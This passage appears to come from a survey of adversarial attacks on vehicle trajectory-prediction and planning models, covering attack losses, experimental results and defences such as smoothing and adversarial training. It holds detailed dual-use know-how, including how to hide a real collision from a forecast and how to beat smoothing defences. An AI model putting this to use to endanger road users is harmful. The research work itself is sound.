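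An attacker may also need to spread the loss over several forecasts, because the ego vehicle makes a new one at every time step. Zhang and colleagues average the loss over successive forecasts, all computed from one altered path. This is harder than changing a single forecast because the same alteration can have opposite effects on successive forecasts. In the constant-velocity model, moving the latest position forward moves the 12th waypoint forward by 13 times as much. One step later, that position is the second latest, and the same change moves the new forecast's 12th waypoint back by 12 times as much. With a limit of 0.2 m per position, an attacker can push a single forecast 5 m forward, but can push five forecasts in a row forward by only about 1 m each.

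### Error in one direction

Zhang and colleagues also use their four directional measures as losses, to make a car appear to change lane or brake:

L_dir = (1/T) Σ (p_t − y_t) · u_t

Here u_t is a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's true path at time t. The dot product keeps only the part of the error in that direction. The forward direction runs from one true position to the next.

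The gradient at each waypoint is u_t / T. It doesn't depend on the size of the error or the exact true position, because changing y_t only adds a constant to the loss. The attacker therefore needs to know which way the road runs but not exactly where the car will be, and the search can start from zero.

An attacker can use the same loss to fake a manoeuvre or hide one. Pushing the forecast to the left makes a car that is driving straight appear to change lane. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the adversarial vehicle was moving left into the ego vehicle's lane, and pushing the forecast to the right made the adversarial vehicle appear to go straight.

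This loss has no natural stopping point, so once the forecast has reached the next lane, the attack keeps pushing it across that lane and off the road, where it may no longer affect the planner. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a path that swings 3 m right and then 3 m left scores zero. If the car is standing still, its successive true positions are the same, so the forward direction is undefined.

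The loss value can also mislead if the model has a consistent bias. In the NGSIM test, Grip++'s clean forecasts lagged behind the real cars by 5.30 m on average. An attack pushed them forward by about 1.5 m, reducing the lag to 3.76 m. Because the forward deviation was still negative, the attack looks like a failure even though it moved the forecasts in the intended direction.

*DTP-Attack* turns such a measure into a yes-or-no test of whether the deviation exceeds a threshold. PGD cannot use this test as its loss, because the test's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The black-box method instead searches for the smallest change to the path that still pushes the deviation over the threshold. A threshold also makes it easier to relate the result to distances on the road. If a forecast drifts steadily sideways over 12 waypoints and its average deviation is 1.85 m, or half a lane, the last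 waypoint is 3.4 m to the side.

### Distance from the clean prediction

Without a ground truth, an attacker can measure how far the output moves from the model's own clean prediction. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, recommend this for models with continuous outputs in general. Their example is a model that colours black-and-white photographs, where nobody knows the true colours. If f(x) is the clean prediction and δ the perturbation, the attacker maximises

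L_clean = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

A loss that measures the average distance from the clean prediction requires only the model and its input. It avoids the bias towards the model's existing error, and in the example it ranks B above A. However, it rewards correcting a forecast as much as making it worse by the same distance. An output identical to the ground truth would lie 1, 2 and 3 m from the clean prediction, for an average of 2.0 m, the same score as output A.

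The loss, a squared distance, also has zero gradient at δ = 0, because it takes its minimum value of zero there. An attack that starts at δ = 0 therefore has no gradient to follow at first. Without the square, the gradient at that point is undefined, and software may return zero or an invalid number, depending on how the programmer wrote the distance.

The constant-velocity model makes this concrete. If the attacker moves the latest position by a and the one before it by b, the squared shift of the 12th waypoint is (13a − 12b)², with the gradient

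2 (13a − 12b) · (13, −12)

At a = b = 0 this is (0, 0), so the search cannot leave that point. If a is 1 cm instead, it is (3.4, −3.1) and the search can proceed. Balda and colleagues start from a random point for this reason.

The random start matters much less for image classifiers, because cross-entropy normally has a non-zero gradient at the original image. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports that a classifier's accuracy under a seven-step attack was 43.2% with a random start and 43.27% with a zero start. But a trajectory attacker who starts at zero with the clean-prediction loss may get back an unchanged input and wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

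The random start can also determine the direction of the attack. For a small perturbation δ, Balda and colleagues approximate the loss by ‖Jδ‖², where J is the model's Jacobian. If the budget limits the overall length of δ, the best δ lies along J's top singular vector, the input direction that J stretches most, and −δ works equally well. In the constant-velocity model, one sign makes the car appear to accelerate and the other makes it appear to brake. An attacker who needs a particular effect should restart the search several times or use a directional loss.

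Balda and colleagues note that if the budget instead limits each input number separately, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. But the maximum of the approximate loss always lies at a corner of the allowed box. For a vehicle's 8 past coordinates, the box has 2⁸ = 256 corners, so an attacker could try them all, whereas the box for a camera image has too many corners to try.

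### A target trajectory

A targeted attack minimises the weighted distance to the waypoints g_t of the chosen false trajectory:

L_target = Σ w_t ‖p_t − g_t‖

The weights w_t add up to 1. Tan and colleagues increase them towards the end of the forecast because the car's final position may matter more than its path. Putting all the weight on the last waypoint gives a targeted version of FDE. The attacker needs no ground truth but has to know the traffic situation well enough to choose a harmful target. In Tan and colleagues' example, the model forecasts that the adversarial vehicle will accelerate into the gap between the ego vehicle and another car.

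They argue that targeted attacks are more expressive than untargeted ones. An attack that maximises the error may send the forecast into either neighbouring lane, though perhaps only one contains a car. With a target, the attacker can specify the manoeuvre's lane, speed and timing. Outputs A and B support this argument, since A is the better attack when judged by ADE and B is the better attack when judged by the lane-change target.

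A drawback of targeted attacks is that the target may be out of reach. Schumann and colleagues say that these attacks often have a narrower range of possible outcomes than other attacks. Tan and colleagues tried to fake a much faster car but fell well short. Their main targets were modest, on average between 0.9 and 2.7 m from the ground truth across four combinations of model and dataset. Their success with these targets shows precise control over fairly small changes.

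Some target trajectories are unreachable with any perturbation budget. The constant-velocity model can only forecast a straight line at constant speed, so no perturbation will make it forecast a swerve into the next lane and back. Neural models have such limits too. Trajectron++ predicts a vehicle's motion through its controls instead of predicting positions directly, so it always outputs a path that a vehicle could follow and cannot reach a target with a sudden sideways jump.

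When a target is out of reach, the search returns the closest output it can find, which may be harmless. For example, if the forecast gets only a third of the way through a lane change, the car appears to stay in its lane. An untargeted attack with the same budget would have pushed the forecast in whichever direction it changed most easily. A target therefore lets the attacker aim for a more ambitious change, but doesn't guarantee a more dangerous result.

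A small distance to the target can also be misleading. In the example, output B is 2.03 m from the target on average, but a correct forecast of the car driving straight on would be only 2.4 m away. B completes the lane change almost perfectly, and nearly all of its remaining distance comes from the model's low estimate of the speed.

A better target would pass through (9, 1), (18, 2.5) and (27, 3.7), keeping the speed of the clean prediction and changing only the lane. Output B is 0.27 m from this target, while the straight-on forecast is 3.13 m from it. It is therefore better to build the target from the clean prediction unless the attack also aims to change the speed.

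### Another vehicle's path

To make the ego vehicle expect a crash, the attacker can pull the forecast for the adversarial vehicle towards the ego vehicle's own future positions, e_t. This is a false-positive collision attack, and Schumann and colleagues give its loss, which the attacker minimises, as

L_FP = min over t of ‖p_t − e_t‖

The attacker has to know where the ego vehicle will be at each moment. A recording provides these positions, but on the road the ego vehicle may brake at the first false forecast, and the positions the attacker expected after that would be wrong.

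Only the time step with the smallest distance between the cars' centres contributes to the gradient, and the cars may collide at a different one. Suppose the ego vehicle drives in the lane to the left, through (10, 4), (20, 4) and (30, 4). Output B is closest to it at the second waypoint, where the centres are 2.83 m apart. The cars are 2 m apart sideways there, so cars 1.7 m wide would not touch. At the third waypoint the centres are 3.0 m apart, but one car is directly behind the other, so cars 4.5 m long would overlap. The gradient therefore comes only from the second waypoint, although the collision happens at the third. Schumann and colleagues count a collision when the outlines of the vehicles overlap, so the time step that determines their loss can differ from the one that counts as a collision.

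Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, compare ways of choosing the point of collision. They attack models that forecast pedestrians' paths, trying to make two of the forecast paths meet. Their simplest loss combines the forecast distances to every neighbour at every time step, which wastes effort on people who are far away. A second version minimises only the smallest distance, but they argue that the closest neighbour is not always the easiest to reach, because models respond unevenly to changes in their input.

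Minimising the smallest distance to any neighbour can steer an attack towards a neighbour it cannot reach. In the constant-velocity model, changes of up to 0.2 m per position can shift the first waypoint by 0.6 m and the 12th by 5 m. Suppose one neighbour will be 1.5 m to the left at the first waypoint and another 4 m to the right at the 12th. The loss pulls the forecast left, where 0.9 m of the gap remains even at the limit, although the attack could have closed the whole gap on the right.

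Their third version lets the search choose. It minimises

Σ w_jt tanh(d_jt) + 0.1 · (size of the perturbation) − 0.5 · (size of the weights)

The weights w_jt add up to 1 and start out equal, and the search adjusts them together with the perturbation. Tanh levels off at large distances, so distant people have little influence on the gradient. The last term rewards uneven weights, and by the end almost all the weight lies on one person at one moment. The search stops as soon as any two forecasts come within a set collision distance. However, the attacker has more settings to tune, and a poor early choice of neighbour may still misdirect the search.

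By contrast, Cao and colleagues add a term that penalises the adversarial vehicle's own path for coming close to other vehicles, so that the attack does not depend on reckless driving. The penalty for each other vehicle is 1 / (d + 1), where d is the distance in metres, so it is 1 at zero distance and 0.09 at 10 m.

A false-negative collision attack hides a real collision instead of inventing one. Let q_t be the path that the adversarial vehicle will actually drive and c_t the clean prediction. The loss that Schumann and colleagues propose is, for a single predicted trajectory,

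L_FN = min over t of ‖q_t − e_t‖ + (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − c_t‖

Minimising the first term steers the real path into the ego vehicle. Minimising the second keeps the forecast close to what the model would have predicted for the original, harmless path. The attacker has to plan both their past and future paths and know the ego vehicle's path. The researchers consider this attack far more dangerous than a false alarm, which causes needless braking, because a hidden collision may leave no time to brake.

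The loss is suitable only when the clean prediction is harmless. If the clean prediction already crosses the ego vehicle's path, staying close to it reveals the attack. The loss also gives a metre the same weight in both terms, so the search may produce a near miss instead of a collision if that keeps the prediction closer to the clean one.

ADE cannot detect this attack. In one version of Schumann and colleagues' test, ADE was 0.105 m under attack and 0.115 m without it, although 72% of the altered paths led to a collision.

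### Stopping, speed and steering

When the model is a planner, its output is the ego vehicle's own path, and the attacker can compute a behaviour from the waypoints without any reference trajectory. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, do this with printed patches in a driving simulator. The vehicle is at (0, 0), so to make it stop they minimise

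L_stop = Σ ‖p_t‖²

This pulls every waypoint back towards the vehicle, and pulls hardest on the most distant ones. If the trajectories in the example were a planner's output, the clean prediction would score 1,134, output A 896 and output B 1,155. The loss therefore favours the slower path (A), and the lane change (B) scores slightly worse than no attack.

To make the vehicle steer off course, they choose a target speed v* and a target steering angle s*, and minimise

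L_steer = a (ℓ − v*)² + (b/T) Σ (β_t − s*)²

ℓ measures the length of the planned path, which reflects speed because the time span is fixed. β_t is the direction of waypoint t as seen from the vehicle, and a and b set the balance between the two parts. The speed part is needed because a waypoint a few centimetres away can lie in the desired direction while the vehicle barely moves. Bouzidi and colleagues' DERAIL loss also uses only the waypoints and combines terms for pressing ahead, drifting sideways and braking.

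The attacker needs the planner's parameters and images of the place where the patch will hang, but no recording of how a human drove there. Since one patch has to work throughout the car's approach, Wong and colleagues sum the loss over images from several drives. They also add terms that favour printable colours and smooth transitions between them.

These losses don't depend on the vehicle's surroundings. A planned stop gets the same L_stop value on a motorway as at a red light, where the vehicle would have stopped anyway. The losses also don't account for software that runs after the planner. Two of the three driving systems that Wong and colleagues attack, NEAT and TCP, compare the waypoints with the next GPS point on the route. If the waypoints point too far away from it, the system steers towards the GPS point instead. Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to this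 rule, so the gradient doesn't account for it. The attack can keep moving the waypoints towards the target angle until they trigger the rule and the vehicle returns to its route.

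## Experiments on recorded traffic: small changes to a vehicle's past positions

Zhang and colleagues were the first to run such attacks on prediction models for automated vehicles. Saadatnejad and colleagues had attacked pedestrian forecasts a year earlier, but did not examine how a false forecast would affect a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues introduced a design in which the experimenter slightly shifts one vehicle's past positions in a recorded scene, runs the model again and compares the new forecast with what the vehicle actually did next. Most later studies keep this design and change the loss, the limits or the model.

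### Models, datasets and limits

The experiments covered three models. FQA uses only positions, Grip++ also uses each vehicle's heading, and Trajectron++ uses speed and acceleration and can also take a map. The scenes came from three datasets, 100 from each. Apolloscape covers city traffic, with three seconds of history and a three-second forecast. NGSIM covers motorways, with three seconds of history and a five-second forecast. nuScenes is the only one with a map, so the experiments ran Trajectron++ there both with and without it, making ten combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, every scene had a separate attack for each of six losses (ADE, FDE and the four directional deviations), or 6,000 attacks in all. Each attack used Adam for up to 100 steps.

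Zhang and colleagues limited the change in each position to 1 metre. They also kept the altered path's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. They included three unaltered positions on either side of the altered stretch when checking these limits, so that the path could not jump where that stretch began or ended.

Each dataset has its own limits, and these differ widely. The largest acceleration along the road that Zhang and colleagues allowed was 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, which is close to emergency braking on a dry road, but only 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM. If a car drives at a steady speed and the attacker shifts its positions alternately forwards and backwards by d metres, the acceleration changes by 4d / Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. The acceleration limit therefore restricts d to about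 62 cm on Apolloscape, 16 cm on nuScenes and 1.5 cm on NGSIM, where positions are only 0.2 seconds apart. Only a smooth drift can shift positions by the full metre. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their follow-up experiments on Apolloscape, where the attacker has the most freedom.

### How far the forecasts moved

On average, the attacks raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. Attacks with a directional loss produced average deviations of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m along the road. The table gives the ADE in metres for each combination.

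| Dataset | Model | Clean ADE | ADE under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | FQA | 2.37 | 5.64 | 3.27 |
| Apolloscape | Grip++ | 1.97 | 7.14 | 5.17 |
| Apolloscape | Trajectron++ | 1.31 | 7.11 | 5.80 |
| NGSIM | FQA | 5.44 | 7.05 | 1.61 |
| NGSIM | Grip++ | 7.29 | 9.24 | 1.95 |
| NGSIM | Trajectron++ | 2.31 | 9.64 | 7.33 |
| nuScenes | FQA | 5.28 | 7.83 | 2.55 |
| nuScenes | Grip++ | 5.46 | 8.32 | 2.86 |
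| nuScenes | Trajectron++, no map | 5.31 | 8.73 | 3.42 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++, map | 2.69 | 6.81 | 4.12 |

Averaged over the ten rows, ADE roughly doubled, from 3.9 m to 7.8 m. The published average increase of 167% is higher, probably because averaging percentages gives most weight to the models with small errors before the attack. For example, the error rose by 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape and by 27% for Grip++ on NGSIM.

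In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded the danger threshold of half a lane width (1.85 m). The count seems to include forward and backward deviations, for which lane width is not a meaningful threshold. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 1.85 m in less than a fifth of a second, and a planner that keeps a normal following distance may hardly react to a forward or backward error of that size.

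Forecasts were worst in scenes where the vehicle was accelerating or braking by more than 1 m/s², such as turns and stops at junctions. ADE was 31% higher in these scenes than in calmer ones when there was no attack, and 20% higher under attack. Much of the danger in these scenes therefore exists without an attacker. Even without an attack, none of the three models could predict from a car's past positions that it was about to stop at a stop sign.

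The other traffic had little effect on the attack. Zhang and colleagues removed half and then all of the other road users from the Apolloscape scenes, and the error under attack stayed about the same. When they replaced the recorded movements of the other vehicles with forecasts, the attack on Grip++ kept 95% of its effect. This makes the attack easier to prepare, because the attacker needs only a rough idea of the surroundings.

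### Smaller changes and longer attacks

On Apolloscape, the attack raised ADE by 239% when it could shift past positions by up to 1 m and targeted only one forecast. Zhang and colleagues then made the attacker's task harder in two ways.

| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Sideways deviation | Deviation along the road | Attacks above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m limit, one forecast | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
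| 0.2 m limit, one forecast | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |
| 1 m limit, 3 seconds of forecasts | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

Cutting the limit on position changes from 1 m to 20 cm left more than a third of the effect on ADE. In the constant-velocity model, whose output is linear, it would have left exactly a fifth. The effect probably shrank less than the limit because the limits on acceleration had already ruled out most of the larger changes, so the attacker could seldom use the full metre. Changes of up to 20 cm are well within a car's ordinary drift in its lane, but they moved the average forecast sideways by 1.31 m.

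The three-second attack has to distort six successive forecasts with one altered path, although the same change can have opposite effects on different forecasts. The average sideways deviation fell to 0.95 m, about half of what Zhang and colleagues consider dangerous, but about one attack in five still exceeded that threshold. This result is more relevant to real driving than the single-forecast result, because a planner that receives one false forecast gets a corrected one half a second later.

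### Whether a map helps

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving prediction models a map. An attacker who drives a car can change its positions but not the road, so a model that also uses a map should rely less on the altered positions. They report that the map reduced Trajectron++'s ADE by 22% on clean inputs and by 31% under attack.

The paper's table of results gives different figures. In the table, the map cut the clean ADE by 49%, from 5.31 m to 2.69 m, and the ADE under attack by 22%, from 8.73 m to 6.81 m. The model with the map was more accurate in both conditions, but the attack added more error to it (4.12 m, against 3.42 m without the map), so by this measure the map did not make the model more robust.

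With the map, attacks moved the forecast sideways by about 2.2 m from its clean value, compared with 2.4 m without it, but the shift along the road grew from 3.6 m to 4.1 m. This may be because a map shows the course of the lanes, which makes some sideways forecasts implausible, but shows little about how fast a particular car will go.

The black-box attack in *DTP-Attack* supports the recommendation more strongly. The attack succeeds if the forecast moves at least 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road and the altered path passes a check of vehicle dynamics. On nuScenes, it succeeded against Trajectron++ in 78% of cases without the map and 41% with it. When the attack aimed for a large ADE, the error rose by 4.3 m without the map and 2.1 m with it. The two studies used different searches and different random scenes, and it is unclear which difference explains why their results disagree. Both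 found that attacks often succeed even when the model uses a map.

### Why the most accurate model was not the most robust

Trajectron++ had by far the lowest clean error on Apolloscape and NGSIM, but FQA had the lowest error under attack on both. The attacks raised error least for FQA and most for Trajectron++ on all three datasets.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inputs each model uses. FQA bases its forecast mainly on the last two positions, so altering earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ also uses speed and acceleration, which the software computes from the positions, so altering any position changes several inputs at once.

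This can only be part of the explanation, because the constant-velocity model also depends on just two positions, yet changes of 20 cm to them moved its 12th waypoint by 5 m. How strongly a model responds to changes in those positions matters as well as how many positions it uses. An accurate model has to react to faint signs that a driver is starting to brake or turn, and an attacker can fake those signs. FQA forecasts curved paths poorly even without an attack, which suggests that it misses many of these signs. Altering one position at a time and measuring how far each model's forecast moves could separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

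These models date from 2019 and 2020. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that supports attacks on either positions or control actions, and reports that current leading models are also vulnerable.

### Smoothing, augmentation and detection

Speed and acceleration changed much more often in the altered paths than in ordinary driving, and Zhang and colleagues based their defences on this difference. Trajectory smoothing replaces each past position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, which flattens zigzags. Data augmentation adds random changes, within the same limits as the attack, to half of the training trajectories, so the model learns to give such changes less weight.

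In the constant-velocity model, moving the latest position forward by 0.2 m and the one before it back by 0.2 m shifted the 12th waypoint by 5.0 m. If the software smooths the second-latest position but not the latest, which has no successor to average with, the two changes cancel in the smoothed position and the shift falls to 2.6 m. An attacker who knows about the smoothing could raise the shift to 3.4 m by also moving the third-latest position back by 0.2 m. A test against an attacker unaware of the defence would therefore overstate how well the defence works. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defence and computes the gradient through it.

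Under that assumption, these were the results on Apolloscape, averaged over the three models:

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing during training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only the paths that a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

Smoothing without retraining does the most harm in normal driving because the model receives paths unlike those it was trained on. The detector reduces this harm by limiting smoothing to the paths it flags, which are those whose variance in acceleration exceeds a threshold. It caught 88% of the adversarial paths but flagged 27% of the normal ones.

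Since attacks would be rare, nearly all of the detector's alarms would be false. If one vehicle in a thousand were adversarial, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct. So many false alarms are tolerable when an alarm leads only to smoothing, which slightly reduces accuracy, but they would rule out using the detector to trigger braking.

The defences also fail when the harmful path is smooth. When Zhang and colleagues hid a real lane change, augmentation and smoothing did not help, and the forecasts showed the manoeuvre about 2.5 seconds later than without the attack. Smoothing did help against an attack in which a car ahead varied its speed to fake braking. That attack had increased the average rearward deviation from 0.22 m to 2.99 m.

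Cao and colleagues retested these defences on nuScenes with 20-step PGD and a 1 m limit on the change to each position. On AgentFormer, a newer prediction model, augmentation and smoothing reduced ADE under attack from 8.57 m to 6.62 m. This 23% reduction is close to the original 26%. The defences also raised ADE without an attack from 1.86 m to 2.13 m.

Their own defence, which uses adversarial training, did far better. At every training step, the model's inputs are attacked and the model is trained to forecast correctly from the altered paths. They combined this with training on clean data and on additional, realistic trajectories. ADE fell to 2.86 m under attack and was 1.95 m on clean data. Zhang and colleagues had rejected adversarial training because it takes too much computation and because a model trained against one attack goal may not resist another. The first objection is resolved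 by the finding that two PGD steps per training step were enough. The second remains open, because both the training and the test used attacks that maximise distance from the truth.

### Steering the forecast to a chosen path

An attacker may be able to cause large errors without being able to control the forecast. Tan and colleagues used TA4TP, an algorithm they describe as the first targeted attack on prediction models, to test whether such control is possible. From a random start, TA4TP takes gradient steps to move the forecast towards a target trajectory. If a position breaks a limit, the algorithm shrinks the change to that position.

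They used Grip++ and Trajectron++ without maps, 100 scenes from each of two datasets, and the same kind of limits as Zhang and colleagues. They ran Adam for up to 100 iterations and obtained the following averages.

| Model and dataset | Target's distance from the truth | Forecast's distance from the target | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.94 m | 0.03 m | 145 s |
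| Grip++, nuScenes | 1.53 m | 0.11 m | 13 s |
| Grip++, Apolloscape | 2.36 m | 0.14 m | 19 s |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 2.70 m | 0.28 m | 162 s |

The forecasts were close to their targets in every case, which random changes did not achieve. When Tan and colleagues randomly moved each past position by up to 2% of the average spacing between positions, the forecasts of Grip++ on Apolloscape stayed 2.26 m from the targets, almost as far as the vehicles' true paths were.

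The forecast missed the target by more when the target was further from the truth. The most distant targets were about three times as far away as the nearest ones, and the miss was nine times as large. But each row involves a different model or dataset, so the table can't isolate the effect of distance. That would require testing increasingly distant targets on the same model and scenes. The failed attempt to fake a much faster car also suggests that distant targets are harder to hit. An attacker can accurately move the forecast to a target within a few metres of the truth, but there is little evidence of control beyond that.

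Tan and colleagues report average clean errors of 0.013 m to 0.45 m, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.31 m to 5.46 m for the same models and datasets, also without maps. An average error of 1.3 cm over three seconds would be extraordinary for any model, and a different random choice of scenes is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The distances to the target don't depend on the clean errors, but the clean errors are not a reliable basis for comparing the robustness of the two models.

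A search that takes 13 to 162 seconds is too slow for live traffic, because the scene changes completely in that time. When limited to 10 iterations, TA4TP took 4 to 39 seconds, but the average miss grew to between 0.08 m and 0.36 m. Tan and colleagues report that this was at least ten times faster, but by their own figures it was three to five times faster with Adam. They suggest that an attacker could compute a library of paths in advance and choose one from it while on the road.

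How well a stored path would work depends on how much the rest of the scene affects the forecast. When Tan and colleagues removed all but one of the other road users from 20 Apolloscape scenes, the miss grew from 0.22 m to 0.33 m for Grip++ and from 0.03 m to 0.10 m for Trajectron++. The attack was slightly easier in dense traffic, though they warn that this may be specific to their set-up. The difference is small enough that a library of stored paths remains plausible for scenes with similar roads and speeds.

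An attacker would also have to drive the path accurately. Tan and colleagues added the same 2% random noise to the finished adversarial paths. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with its position recorded twice per second, this noise is up to 10 cm. The forecasts still ended an average of 0.10 m to 0.51 m from the targets, so the attack does not depend on perfect driving. But independent random noise is a poor model of a driver's errors, which tend to persist from one moment to the next.

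### What a recording leaves out

In all these experiments, the other drivers do what they did in the recording, even if a car beside them now alternately speeds up and slows down. The ego vehicle does not respond either, so a forecast error of 5 m counts the same whether a planner would brake hard or ignore it. To measure how forecast errors affect driving, Zhang and colleagues needed a planner and a simulator. In their simulation, one falsely predicted lane change caused a hard brake.

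The altered car's future is also fixed, although its past has changed. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) lists this mismatch as a key limitation of earlier attacks. The mismatch may account for part of the measured error, most likely with the loosest limits and in scenes with braking or turning, where the errors were also largest.

The limits on speed and acceleration do not guarantee that a car could drive the path. When Cao and colleagues ran this type of search, about a tenth of the resulting paths broke physical limits, and one turned nearly 90 degrees within a short distance.

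### Altering a planner's inputs on a test car

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, published in May 2026, tests PGD attacks on live data instead of a recording. Its planners, which output the ego vehicle's path 20 steps ahead, were trained on recorded drives through junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. They then ran on an Audi Q8 test car at three crossings while PGD altered their inputs.

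The attack changes a list of 97 numbers that describes the current scene, not a vehicle's past positions. The list contains 4 numbers for the ego vehicle's motion, 3 for its position and direction in the lane and the lane's curvature, 8 for each of the ten nearest road users, and 10 that mark which of those ten entries are real. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 and could change each number by at most 0.05 in total.

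ADE was 0.05 m to 0.07 m on unaltered inputs and 3.2 m to 3.9 m under PGD. FDE under PGD was 5.3 m to 8.0 m. A single FGSM step with the same budget produced an ADE of 1.1 m to 1.5 m, so a test with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the error that PGD produced.

How much a budget of 0.05 can change an input depends on the input's unit, because the researchers did not rescale the inputs. It allows a change of 5 cm in a neighbour's position and 0.05 m/s in its speed. If the lane's curvature is in the usual unit (1 divided by the radius in metres), a change of 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The researchers attacked all 97 inputs together, so we can't tell from the results how much of the error came from changing the curvature. The attack also changed the markers and the codes for types of road user, which are normally whole numbers, so software could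 detect these changes by checking for fractions.

The study compares a simple neural network, a transformer (a network that weighs the road users against one another) and a network that learned to imitate drivers by trying to fool a second network. The researchers conclude that these designs differ markedly in robustness. The PGD results hardly support this, because a different planner had the lowest ADE at each crossing and all nine values lie within 0.7 m of one another. There is firmer evidence that an error of a few centimetres without an attack did not protect any of the planners when they were attacked.

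The study assumes that the attacker has already bypassed or compromised the perception software and can write to the planner's inputs. An attacker could not produce these changes by driving a car nearby. The sensor data came from a moving car, but the test was open-loop because the researchers did not connect the planners' output to the steering or brakes.

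## Experiments on recorded traffic: changes that a real vehicle could drive

A driver can change a car's position only by accelerating, braking or steering. An attack that alters positions directly may produce a path that no car could drive, so the attacker has to check the path afterwards. A second group of attacks alters the control actions (acceleration and path curvature) and computes the positions from them. The prediction error these attacks can still cause varies widely between experiments.

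### Altering acceleration and curvature

Cao and colleagues introduced this method for prediction models in AdvDO, and Schumann and colleagues extended it to datasets that record only positions. Both use a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. Its state is the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. The control actions are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. In Schumann and colleagues' version, the state changes over one time step Δt as follows:

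v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t) κ(t) Δt

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1) cos θ(t+1) Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1) sin θ(t+1) Δt

Successive positions give the speeds and headings, and the first two equations then give the control actions:

a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t)) / Δt  and  κ(t) = (θ(t+1) − θ(t)) / (v(t) Δt)

The attack has five steps:

1. Recover the acceleration and curvature at each time step from the recorded path.
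2. Add a perturbation to each of them, and clip it to its limits.
3. Run the bicycle model forward from the recorded starting state to get the altered path.
4. Give the altered path to the prediction model and compute the loss from its forecast.
5. Pass the gradient back through the prediction model and then through the bicycle model, change the perturbation accordingly, and return to step 2.

Cao and colleagues repeat this loop 30 times and Schumann and colleagues 100 times. The gradient in step 5 is

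∇L = Bᵀ Jᵀ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted waypoints, and J is the prediction model's Jacobian. B is the Jacobian of the bicycle model, which lists how far each past position moves when each control action changes. A penalty on the past positions does not involve the forecast, so its gradient is multiplied only by Bᵀ.

An early change in speed or heading moves every later position, so clipping the control actions does not keep the car near its recorded path. Both attacks therefore add a penalty for straying from that path, with a tolerance of 1 m in AdvDO and 0.9 m in Schumann and colleagues' attack.

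Recovering the control actions takes more than applying the equations. Positions in nuScenes are half a second apart, which is too far for an accurate estimate of acceleration and curvature, so Cao and colleagues first fill in the path. They draw straight lines between the recorded positions, then adjust the control actions over five optimisation steps until the denser path passes through those positions and stays within a car's physical limits. Reversing is also a problem, because a car that stops and backs up seems to turn by 180 degrees on the spot, which would need an impossible curvature. Schumann and colleagues therefore treat an apparent turn of more than 90 degrees in one time step as a change in the sign of the speed.

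Limits on each control action do not guarantee that a car could drive the path. Schumann and colleagues let the attack change each acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. A car's sideways acceleration is its speed squared times the curvature of its path. At 50 km/h (about 14 m/s), a curvature of 0.05 per metre produces almost 10 m/s², which is about the most that ordinary tyres can hold on a dry road. This curvature limit is safe for a car turning slowly at a junction, but on a fast road it would have to shrink as the speed rises.

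### Smooth changes in the constant-velocity model

The constant-velocity model shows why this method produces smoother driving. Suppose it receives four positions, half a second apart, and the attacker adds a₁, a₂ and a₃ to the three accelerations between them. The 12th waypoint then moves forward by

3.75 a₁ + 3.5 a₂ + 3.25 a₃ metres

All three coefficients are positive, so the gradient makes the same change at every step, such as increasing the speed. In the attack on positions, the coefficients were 13 and −12, so the gradient moved two neighbouring positions in opposite directions and the path became jerky.

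If the attacker adds 0.5 m/s² at every step, the positions move as follows.

| | First position | Second | Third | Latest | 12th waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward shift | 0 m | 0.125 m | 0.375 m | 0.75 m | 5.25 m |

The attack on positions needed an acceleration change of 2.4 m/s² to move the same waypoint by 5.0 m. The gentler attack, however, moved the car 75 cm from its recorded path, compared with 20 cm for the attack on positions.

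However, the new forecast may be correct. The car is now travelling 0.75 m/s faster than in the recording. If the driver keeps that speed for six seconds, the car will be where the model predicts, 5.25 m ahead of its recorded position. Comparing the forecast with the recording would still give an average error of 3.2 m.

### AdvDO's results on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues ran AdvDO on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, against AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' position attack, which takes its limits from the speeds and accelerations in the dataset. Cao and colleagues consider those limits unreliable because the largest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², about twice what a sports car can reach. They also object that the position attack limits how fast the car's heading changes instead of how tightly it turns. They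 therefore ran the position attack again, with limits for a real car and a limit on curvature. The table gives the ADE in metres.

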